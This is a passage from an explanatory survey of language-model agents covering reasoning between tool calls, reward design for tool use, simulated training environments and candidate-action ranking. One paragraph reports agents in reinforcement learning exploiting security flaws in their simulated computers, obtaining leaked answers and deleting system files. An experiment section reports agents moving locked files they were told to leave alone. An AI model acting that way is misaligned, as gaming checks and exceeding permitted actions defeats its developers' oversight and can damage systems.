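Moving the reasoning to the front raised the scores of all four OpenAI models by 11 to 20 points. The empty phrase did not lower the scores of three of them. GPT-4-0613 did best with no thoughts, completing 42 of 60 tasks compared with 16 under ReAct.

Claude 3 Opus is the exception, since plain ReAct beat every variant that altered its thoughts. It completed 34 of 60 tasks with ReAct and 18 with the empty phrase, a gap too large to put down to chance. Its lead of four tasks over the reasoning-first version could easily be chance. With 60 tasks, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. (The 10 points that Bhambri and colleagues give would require 100 tasks.)

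The most consistent result was that no model completed more than 7% of its tasks when both examples came from another type of task, even though the household and the available actions were the same. Such examples also hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo when it did all its reasoning first instead of interleaving it with actions, lowering its score from 46.6% to 10.4%.

These results undercut the claim that ReAct's success on ALFWorld came from reasoning, at least for the OpenAI models, but they don't show that thoughts are useless in general. The first version of the study by Verma and colleagues tested only ALFWorld. The journal version added WebShop, but all the scores there are 8% or lower, which is too low to compare the methods. Neither version repeated the HotpotQA or Fever tests. The experiments also measured how well a model copied a format. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because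 it added explanations that the game could not interpret.

### Planning first and executing afterwards

In a plan-then-execute agent, the model not only reasons first but also writes the whole list of actions in one output. The harness then runs them in order without calling the model again.

Planning all the actions in advance saves queries. Suppose a task takes ten actions, the initial input is 2,000 tokens long, and each step adds 300. An agent that queries the model before every action, and once more for the final message, makes 11 queries and reads 38,500 tokens. An agent that plans first makes two queries, one to write the plan and one to report the result, and reads about 7,000 tokens. Caching narrows the gap in computation, but the first agent must still wait for the model 11 times.

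The disadvantage is that the plan can't take account of what the agent finds on the way. Some missing details are easy to fill in later. A plan for moving the budget meeting could refer to "the identifier returned by the first search", and the harness could insert `evt_482`. Choosing a new time is harder because it depends on what else is in Friday's calendar. If the afternoon turned out to be full, a fixed plan might double-book the user instead of asking what to do. A sensible compromise is to return to the model for a new plan when something unexpected happens, but the harness must be able to detect this, and a full calendar does not produce an error message.

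The critics' reasoning-first variant does not test this design, because the model still read each observation before choosing its next action. Bhambri and colleagues also had to remove specific locations from the early thoughts, since the agent could not yet know where the objects were. They note that the variant is possible only because the ALFWorld household does not change on its own.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured what happens when an agent acts on an old conclusion after the world has changed. The agent had to move unlocked files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. A background job occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. In 75 test cases, the job locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, the open model Qwen3-8B moved the locked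 file in 31 cases. Removing its old notes reduced this to 10. Fresh reasoning with the notes still in place again helped only partly, reducing the number to 21.

### Models trained to reason between tool calls

ReAct prompts had to include examples of thoughts. Current reasoning models write thoughts without examples because their developers train them to. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the first stage of this training. The developers generated many trajectories with thinking between the actions and observations, fine-tuned the model on those that scored well, and then used reinforcement learning. The critics' question about the content of the thoughts still applies to such models, though their finding about worked examples does not directly apply.

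Mouseli and Moayedi answered it for two such models in their file task, using a stricter version of the empty-phrase test. They took 400 saved decision points per model and changed only the text just before the next command. The table gives the percentage of move or delete attempts that targeted a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning has tokens | 47 | 40 |
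| Reasoning from a different episode | 82 | 40 |
| An accurate table of every file's location and lock | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

Here the content of the reasoning clearly mattered. Extra tokens without content gave no benefit, and even a correct table of the facts was much less useful than the model's own reasoning, probably because the reasoning also connects the facts to the rule about locked files and to the next command. The percentages rest on only 25 to 128 attempts each, but the difference between the first and last rows is large for both models.

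A second experiment showed that the model's action depends strongly on its written reasoning, so faulty or altered reasoning can lead directly to a forbidden action. The experiment gave Qwen3-8B 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the locked file. When it received the reasoning written for the other history, it moved the file in 43 pairs, even though its own history showed that the file was locked.

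Extra thinking doesn't help every agent. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) required customer-service agents to use a "think" tool before every step. Like a ReAct thought, the tool only adds text to the context. The requirement helped the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks. GPT-4.1 improved on airline tasks, but its retail score fell from 63% to 52%. GPT-4o's airline score fell from 30% to 19%. OpenAI did not train GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o as reasoning models, so their results are better evidence about forced thinking than about models trained to think.

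*DeepTool* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason between tool calls, varied the number of thinking tokens allowed per step and found that allowing enough was crucial.

### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

ReAct kept every thought in the context. Reasoning models write far more, so developers must decide whether to return old reasoning to the model at later steps. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the big providers' rules, which differ. OpenAI recommends carrying reasoning forward, and Google warns that results may get worse without it. Anthropic requires the reasoning from the current series of tool calls, but its servers strip reasoning from older turns. DeepSeek advises developers to discard old reasoning.

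Li and colleagues measured the effect on eight open models, using up to 794 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. A turn here begins with a new user message and may contain many tool calls. The agent always kept the current turn's reasoning and the full record of past actions and results. The table shows the percentage of sessions completed successfully.

| Model | All reasoning kept | Dropped from the first 40% of turns | Dropped from all earlier turns |
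|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 23.8 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Dropping all earlier reasoning severely hurt Baichuan-M2-32B's performance but made almost no difference to that of two other models of the same size. Differences in training are a plausible cause, though Li and colleagues did not test this. The standard chat format for Qwen3 already removes old reasoning, which may be why dropping it had so little effect on those two models.

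Removing an agent's earlier reasoning can create extra work even when its success rate doesn't change. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed six calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, because it had to work out its plan again. R1-Distill-14B sometimes got stuck after losing the reasoning from its early turns, and in one session it issued the same file-listing command 418 times.

Other studies found more benefit from keeping the reasoning. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 3–5% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark's multi-turn tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3-8B above, where the 95% interval allows a gain of at most 2.2 points. Differences between the two harnesses may explain the discrepancy. In *DeepTool*, keeping the reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks.

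The effect also depends on the task. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, found that dropping earlier reasoning lowered four models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a version of HotpotQA. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, it made no clear difference to how often four Qwen3 models succeeded, but it helped gpt-oss-20b, which solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and 3 with it.

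The effect of keeping old reasoning may also depend on the length of the task. In Mouseli and Moayedi's eight-turn episodes, keeping it reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of lock violations by only half a percentage point when the model reasoned afresh at each step. In sixteen-turn episodes, the rate was 4.6% when they kept only the commands and observations, and 1.7% when they kept everything. Keeping the commands, observations and the model's short visible replies, but not its full reasoning, did not lower the rate (4.8%).

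Dropping reasoning shortens the input but does not always save computation, because changing the input limits how much earlier work the server can reuse. Wisznia and colleagues give the example of a model that has read a 16,000-token task and written 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token action. The next step adds 500 tokens of input and 100 tokens of output. If the server has saved its work on everything so far, it processes only the 600 new tokens when the reasoning is kept, but 700 when it is dropped, because it must redo its work on the action that followed the deleted text. If the server saves only its work on the input, and not on text the model wrote, it processes 2,700 tokens when the reasoning is kept and 700 when it is dropped.

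Over whole ScienceWorld runs with Qwen3-8B, an agent that dropped its reasoning cost 1.74 times as much to run as one that kept it when the server reused all its earlier work, and 0.34 times as much when the server reused nothing. With full reuse, keeping only the latest five blocks of reasoning cost about four times as much as keeping them all, because each time the agent dropped the oldest block, the server had to process everything after it again.

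## How models are trained to use tools

Developers first taught models to call tools by training them on ordinary text with tool calls inserted, and then by training them to imitate recorded trajectories. Most now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### Toolformer: calls inserted into ordinary text

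In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. They gave the model a few handwritten examples for each tool and had it propose calls at many points in a large collection of web text. They then ran every call and kept those whose results helped the model predict the words that followed.

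The filter uses the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. For a call at position $i$ in a text $x$, the loss with some extra text $z$ placed in front is

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1})$$

The weights $w$ fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that. $L_i^+$ is the loss when $z$ contains the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call if

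$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that can differ between tools.

One of the texts gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Suppose that "6,853" is a single token, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.01 with no call, 0.02 after a question about the river's length, and 0.8 after the question and its answer. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the difference in loss is ⅓ × ln(0.8/0.02), or about 1.23, so the call passes a threshold of 1. If the answer raised the probability only to 0.1, the difference would be about 0.54 and the filter would remove the call. The filter also compares the answered question with an unanswered one because the question alone can make the next token easier to predict.

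The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls. On T-REx, which tests whether a model can complete factual statements, it scored 53.5%, compared with 34.9% when it could not make calls and 39.8% for the much larger GPT-3. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems, calls raised its score from 14.8% to 40.4%. To get these results, the researchers had to make the model start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. With ordinary decoding, it called a tool on only 40% of T-REx items and scored 47.8%.

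The method could not have produced the calendar assistant. It sampled each call independently, so the training text had no examples of one call using another's result. Its filter kept only calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. That suits tools that return information, but not `update_event`, which is useful because it changes the calendar. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

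### Imitating recorded trajectories

A recorded trajectory can show a whole chain of calls. In imitation training, also known as supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

over the recorded actions. The recordings can come from people, a stronger model or a simulation. Yao and colleagues used this method when they fine-tuned small PaLM models on successful ReAct trajectories. It can go a long way. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 60 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, after training on simulated trajectories without dedicated reinforcement learning.

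A model trained by imitation learns from contexts that somebody else's actions produced, so it may get little practice at noticing and recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake at 2% of steps, about 45% of its 30-step attempts will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.98^{30}$). After a mistake, the context includes a wrong call or an error message, which the recordings seldom contain if the developers kept only clean successes.

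Developers can insert faults into the recordings and show how to recover. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, PALADIN, and four others on tool choice. The test did not measure recovery, which is PALADIN's main purpose. With the original tools, PALADIN reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate of choosing a wrong or non-existent tool from 22.8% to 15.4%. When the researchers replaced the right tool with an equivalent under another name, PALADIN increased the rate from 50.4% to 54.6%. This suggests that the model had partly learned tool names instead of learning to read descriptions. Some training sets counter this by randomising the names of tools and arguments.

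### Reinforcement learning, step by step

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in contexts that its own actions have produced. For each task, the harness runs several attempts, which differ because the model samples its tokens at random. A program scores each attempt, and the training software compares the scores within the group. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

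$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the calendar assistant makes four attempts to move the budget meeting, and a program rewards each attempt based on whether the event ends up in a free slot on Friday afternoon. The central step of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, is to subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. In practice, a tiny constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.

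| Attempt | What the agent does | Tool calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches both days, moves the event to a free hour | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Tries to move an event with an invented identifier | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Searches both days, moves the event to an hour already taken | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Runs each search three times, moves the event to a free hour | 7 | 1 | +1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The software then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts 1 and 4 and lowers it for those in attempts 2 and 3. It does so by maximising

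$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_j I_{i,j}}\sum_j I_{i,j}\,\min\bigl(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,j},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, four in this case, and $\rho_{i,j}$ is the new probability of the $j$-th token in attempt $i$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits the size of the change. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a successful attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

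The factor $I_{i,j}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens in tool results. The calendar software wrote the list of events in $o_2$, so rewarding the model for those tokens would teach it to predict what a calendar contains instead of how to search one.

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Tasks must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so training makes even the needless repeated searches in attempt 4 more likely.

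### Search-R1 and ToolRL

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions, letting it search a copy of Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and the model could search again before answering. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Good searches and tidy formatting earned no additional reward. They trained the model on two sets of questions, one of them HotpotQA, and tested it on seven.

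The best version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1%. The same model family averaged 30.4% with one automatic search before each answer, 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search tool, and 20.7% after imitation training. The best version was trained with tool results left out of the update, and including them lowered the average to 34.3%. It used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going instead of relying on a group average. Comparing attempts within groups sped up learning, but the reward eventually collapsed, and the same starting model reached only 35.0%.

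A reward for the final answer alone gives no partial credit. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, instead compared each call with a reference call. They gave one point for the right output format and between −3 and 3 points for correctness. To get the correctness score, they added up the matches in tool names, argument names and argument values, and rescaled the total:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{match score}}{\text{maximum score}} - 3$$

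In the dice example, a call might have the right function and argument names but use the probability for a fair die. It gets 1 point for the function's name, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the two correct values, which is 4 out of 5. Its correctness score is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, so with the format point its reward is 2.8 out of 4. This lets training favor a nearly correct call over a call to the wrong function, whereas a reward for the final answer would be the same for both.

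The researchers trained four small models on 4,000 examples, sampling four responses to each. The table gives overall accuracy on the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Imitation of 4,000 examples | Imitation of 400, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 46.4 | 53.0 |
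| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation on the Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The gains were mostly on single-turn calls. In multi-turn conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 18% of the time and the other three models less than 4%. These rates were probably low in part because the researchers had split longer trajectories into separate steps for training.

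Starting with imitation made the Qwen models worse, which Qian and colleagues attributed to memorisation. Large developers still usually start with it. The small Qwen models may not have needed it partly because they could already write some correct calls, which gave reinforcement learning successes to build on. In a long task that a model almost never completes, every attempt in nearly every group would score zero, leaving reinforcement learning little to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) on data that got the model to combine reasoning with tool calls at least occasionally.

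### Simulated tools and users

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, tools that keep working over thousands of uses, and a reliable way to check success. For coding tasks, DeepSeek collected bug reports from public GitHub projects, together with the changes that fixed them, and built a working copy of each project. It accepted a copy only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that already passed. This produced 24,667 tasks. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a second source of tasks, in which software inserts bugs into working code and writes matching bug reports.

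Office work and travel planning have no ready-made tests, so DeepSeek had an agent build the tasks and the tests. The agent first collects data on a subject, such as hotels and restaurants, and stores it in a database. It writes tools that read the database, then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that tests solutions. The solution may use only the tools and must pass the test. The agent then makes the task harder in stages, adding tools where necessary.

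In one training task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser if the hotel is cheaper. Finding a plan that meets all these conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a given plan meets them.

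DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were hard for other models too. On a sample of 50, GPT-5 solved 62% at the first attempt and an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model's performance on τ²-bench and two benchmarks of MCP tools, although no tools from those benchmarks were used in training. Reinforcement learning on only code and search tasks brought no improvement on these benchmarks. This is good evidence that practice with invented tools carries over to unfamiliar ones, and that variety in the training tasks helps.

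Other developers use a language model to simulate the tools. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, developers gathered real MCP servers from a public registry and tested their tools. The live servers were too unstable for training and limited the number of requests, so a language model simulated them instead. It read each tool's documentation and the record of the interaction so far, checked the arguments and wrote a realistic result. This works for any documented tool, but the simulator can invent facts that contradict its earlier results. *EnvFactory* (2026) avoids that problem by generating programs that store the environment's state, but each program must be built and verified. *SynthTools* (2025) makes 73,883 simulated tools and 79,925 checkable tasks publicly available.

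A simulated user can teach an agent to ask questions. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the task description deliberately leaves out information that only the simulated user has. An agent that makes up the missing value will usually fail, so training favours asking. The score comes from a rubric listing what a good attempt should do. *Agent World Model* (2026) bases the reward on a judgement of the outcome, but a malformed call ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1. Stopping early also saves computation.

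By September 2026, DeepSeek was running millions of these simulated computers at once. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company kept to standard training algorithms and put nearly all its effort into tasks and environments, which it credits with essentially all the gains from this stage of training. It copied the interfaces of business software that its employees and partners used, and rebuilt situations in which earlier models had failed. Several agents attempted each new coding task while another inspected the results for factual errors, unfair tests and ways to cheat.

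The inspection was necessary because reinforcement learning rewards any behavior that passes the check. During training, agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the simulated computers and obtained leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages. Some deleted system files and crashed their own environment, and the developers counted these crashes as failed attempts.

### Deciding whether to call at all

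Tool calls take time and money, and a poor result can mislead the model. A call is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs these drawbacks. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement in *To Call or Not to Call* by having seven models do the same tasks without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose whether to use. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. The table gives the factual accuracy of their answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

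| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Share searched when choosing | Better result picked in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
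| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Few of the models chose case by case whether to search, since some searched almost every time and one never did. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the subjects, with no measurable improvement. Forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search improved 44% of the answers that needed help but worsened 32% of those that were already good.

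The last column overstates what a better policy could achieve because it uses the higher of two scores for each subject. That would raise the average even if searching made no difference and the scores varied only by chance. In every row, always searching scored at least as well as letting the model choose. So on this task, missed searches hurt accuracy more than needless ones, which mainly wasted money.

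Excess calls hurt accuracy more with a calculator. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator 97% of the time and got 2% right. When it was limited to calls on 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. The calculator was exact, but the model often failed to use it properly.

Models call tools too often partly because training rewards correct answers however many calls they took. In the calendar example, attempt 4 made four unnecessary calls but received the same advantage as attempt 1. If extra searches occasionally turn a wrong answer into a correct one and never reduce the reward, training will tend to increase their number. The model in *Search-R1* made more searches as training went on, though many of those were useful.

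Other rewards can have the same effect. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, their smallest model recognised only 5% of the cases in which no available tool fitted the request, compared with 56% under the ordinary reward. The longer reasoning had apparently led it to find uses for irrelevant tools.

A penalty term subtracts from the reward for each tool call. *MATCH* (2026), a study of rewards for tool use, cites the OTC-PO method as an example. Suppose a successful attempt at moving the meeting loses 0.05 per call. The four rewards become 0.85, 0, 0 and 0.65, and the advantages become about +1.24, −0.98, −0.98 and +0.72. Training still favours both successes, but more so the one with fewer calls. The penalty should not apply to failures, because otherwise, when every attempt in a group fails, the agent that gave up soonest would get the highest reward.

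Even a tiny penalty per call can have a strong effect once the model has mastered a task. If all four attempts succeed, three with three calls and one with seven, the advantages are +0.58 for each short attempt and −1.73 for the long one. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.001 per call would give practically the same numbers. Training would discourage the long but correct attempt as strongly as a failure, and it might also discourage useful checks, such as finding out whether Priya is free.

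*ToolVision* (2026) trains models to use image tools with a reward that depends on the question. Before reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question with and without tools. Successful tool calls earn extra reward only on questions where tools measurably helped, while a penalty for overuse applies to every question. The comparison requires many additional attempts, but the model no longer has to learn a tool's value from a uniform reward rule.

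Developers can also control a model's tool calls from outside, without changing the model. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's hidden state whether it would answer badly without a search. When searches were allowed for 40% of subjects, using the classifier's choices instead of the model's own raised Qwen3-30B-IT's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma 3 27B's from 0.67 to 0.71. Part of the gain comes from a weak comparison, because the classifier ranked all the subjects first, while the models' own choices to search were followed in order of arrival until the budget ran out. Predicting whether a call would help proved much harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

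## Proposing and ranking candidate actions

An agent can collect several candidate actions, estimate how good each one is, and carry out the best instead of the first one its model writes. Researchers developed this approach on text games, where there are far too many possible commands to try them all and a score shows how well the agent is doing. They later applied it to robots and websites.

### Why trial and error fails in text games

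More than 200 billion four-word commands are possible in *Zork I*, but most are ungrammatical. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of possible commands by using templates such as "put _ in _". Their software, Jericho, connects learning agents to text games and extracts each game's templates and vocabulary. A typical game has about 200 templates with up to two blanks and 700 words to fill them, which still allows 200 × 700², or 98 million, commands. The 237 templates in *Zork I* allow 115 million.

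Perhaps only a hundred of these commands would change anything in the game at a given moment. An agent guessing at random among all 98 million would need about a million attempts, on average, to find one. Even the commands that change something rarely earn points, because the games mostly reward solving puzzles. Reinforcement learning therefore has almost no successes to learn from at first.

Jericho offers a shortcut called the admissible-action handicap. The software saves the game, fills a template with objects that are present, runs the command and checks whether the game's internal record of objects has changed. It then reloads the saved game and tries the next combination. *Zork I* has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, so a room with ten objects requires at most 237 × 10², or 23,700, trials. The agent receives the commands that worked and only has to choose among them.

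The list of valid actions shows the agent more than which commands are grammatical. If "open case with key" is on the list, the agent learns that the key fits without having to try it. The method also requires software to save, reload and inspect the world's internal state, which few real services allow.

Choosing well remained hard even with the list of candidate actions. Across 32 games, an agent that learned to choose from the list averaged 10.7% of the maximum score. An agent that picked its own templates and words averaged 6.1%, although the list had guided its training. Random choice among 11 common commands, such as "north" and "take all", averaged 1.8%.

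### CALM: a language model proposes, a second network ranks

In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao and colleagues replaced Jericho's list with suggestions from a language model. People who play text games try "open door" long before "eat door", and a model can learn this habit from records of their play. The researchers collected 426 transcripts covering 590 games, which gave 223,527 pairs of a context and the command a person typed next. They removed the games they planned to test on, which left 193,588 pairs, and used 90% of these to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The training minimised

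$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(a,c)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,\log p_\theta(a \mid c)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is ordinary imitation training. The resulting model, CALM, proposes the $k$ most probable commands in each situation. This set is written $A_{\text{LM}}(c,k)$, and $k$ was normally 30.

CALM's probabilities reflect what people tend to type, not what earns points in a particular game. A second network therefore learns a value $Q_\phi(o,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ on seeing observation $o$. After each move, which brings a reward $r$ and a new observation $o'$ in a new context $c'$, training reduces

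$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}(\phi) = \Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{LM}}(c',k)} Q_\phi(o',a') - Q_\phi(o,a)\Bigr)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses among the candidates with probability

$$\pi_\phi(a \mid o) = \frac{\exp Q_\phi(o,a)}{\sum_{a' \in A_{\text{LM}}(c,k)} \exp Q_\phi(o,a')}$$

The sum has 30 terms instead of billions, so a computer can work it out.

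In the living room of *Zork I*, a rug hides a trap door. Suppose that moving the rug earns no points, the best next command, "open trap door", has an estimated value of 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Training then pushes the estimated value of "move rug" towards 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In this way, the value of a reward spreads back to the commands that led to it. If the only other candidates were "east" and "open case", each with a value of 2, the agent would move the rug about 86% of the time.

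The ranking network can't choose a command that CALM leaves out. Yao and colleagues checked CALM's candidates against complete solutions of the games and found that the top 15 contained about 30% of the admissible commands. Increasing the number of candidates from 15 to 30 added about ten percentage points but lowered their average quality. The table shows how the number of candidates affected the final score.

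| Commands proposed | Average share of the maximum score (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.4 |
| 40 | 9.2 |

Ten candidates were too few because the most probable commands are usually common ones, such as "east", and puzzles often need longer ones, such as "open case with key". The differences between 20, 30 and 40 candidates are too small to support a firm conclusion, especially as most of these variants had only one training run. Leaving out the right command matters more in long puzzles. If the candidates included the right command 80% of the time, they would include every command needed for a ten-step puzzle only about 11% of the time.

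With 30 candidates, CALM scored 9.4% over 28 games, while NAIL, the best earlier agent that did not use Jericho's list, scored 5.6%. The gain of 3.8 percentage points, or 69% in relative terms, came entirely from three games, *Detective*, *Snacktime* and *Inhumane*. The two agents scored about the same over the other 25. Both parts of the system were necessary. Random choice among CALM's candidates scored 1.8%, and GPT-2 without training on the transcripts did not write commands that the games could parse.

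The two agents with access to the admissible list still did better on average, at up to 13.0%, though CALM beat both on eight games. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM helped on those games by leaving out commands that work but no person would bother with, such as "throw egg at sword".

### An agent without a language model

In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the language model was needed. Their agent has fewer than two million parameters, compared with GPT-2's 117 million. During training, it takes a random command from Jericho's admissible list with probability $\epsilon$ and follows its own policy otherwise. It also learns from the valid templates and objects in the list. In testing, the agent writes commands without the list.

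On ten games it averaged 33% of the maximum score, compared with 15% for CALM. In *Zork I* it scored 46 points to CALM's 30. On a set of 29 games it beat CALM in only 14, but its average was more than 50% higher.

Ryu and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because all the earlier methods also used admissible actions in training. This isn't quite true of CALM, which learned from what people typed. Ryu and colleagues' result shows that a small network is enough when the environment can list the commands that work. An office assistant has no such list for its calendar or email, so it needs another source of sensible proposals.

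A game's text can also narrow the choice of commands. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fills Jericho's templates only with words from the current descriptions, with up to 24 candidate words at a time. For the 237 templates of *Zork I*, that leaves at most about 137,000 commands instead of 115 million. Its training runs took a median of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.1 hours for a CALM-style agent.

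### SayCan: useful and possible

A robot has far fewer actions than a text-game player, but a sensible action may be impossible where the robot is standing. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot 551 skills. Each skill is a short task, such as finding a sponge, with a description in words and a learned program that controls the robot's movements. Their system, SayCan, does not let the language model write an action freely. It asks how probable the model finds each skill's description as the next step, and multiplies this by the estimated chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state:

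$$\text{score}(\ell) = p(\ell \mid i) \times p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is a skill's description, $i$ is the user's instruction and the steps already taken, and $s$ is the current state. The success estimate comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning on attempts, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it failed.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented.

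| Skill | Probability that it is the right next step | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The language model alone would select picking up the sponge, but the product is higher for finding one first. Once the robot has found the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and that skill could then score highest.

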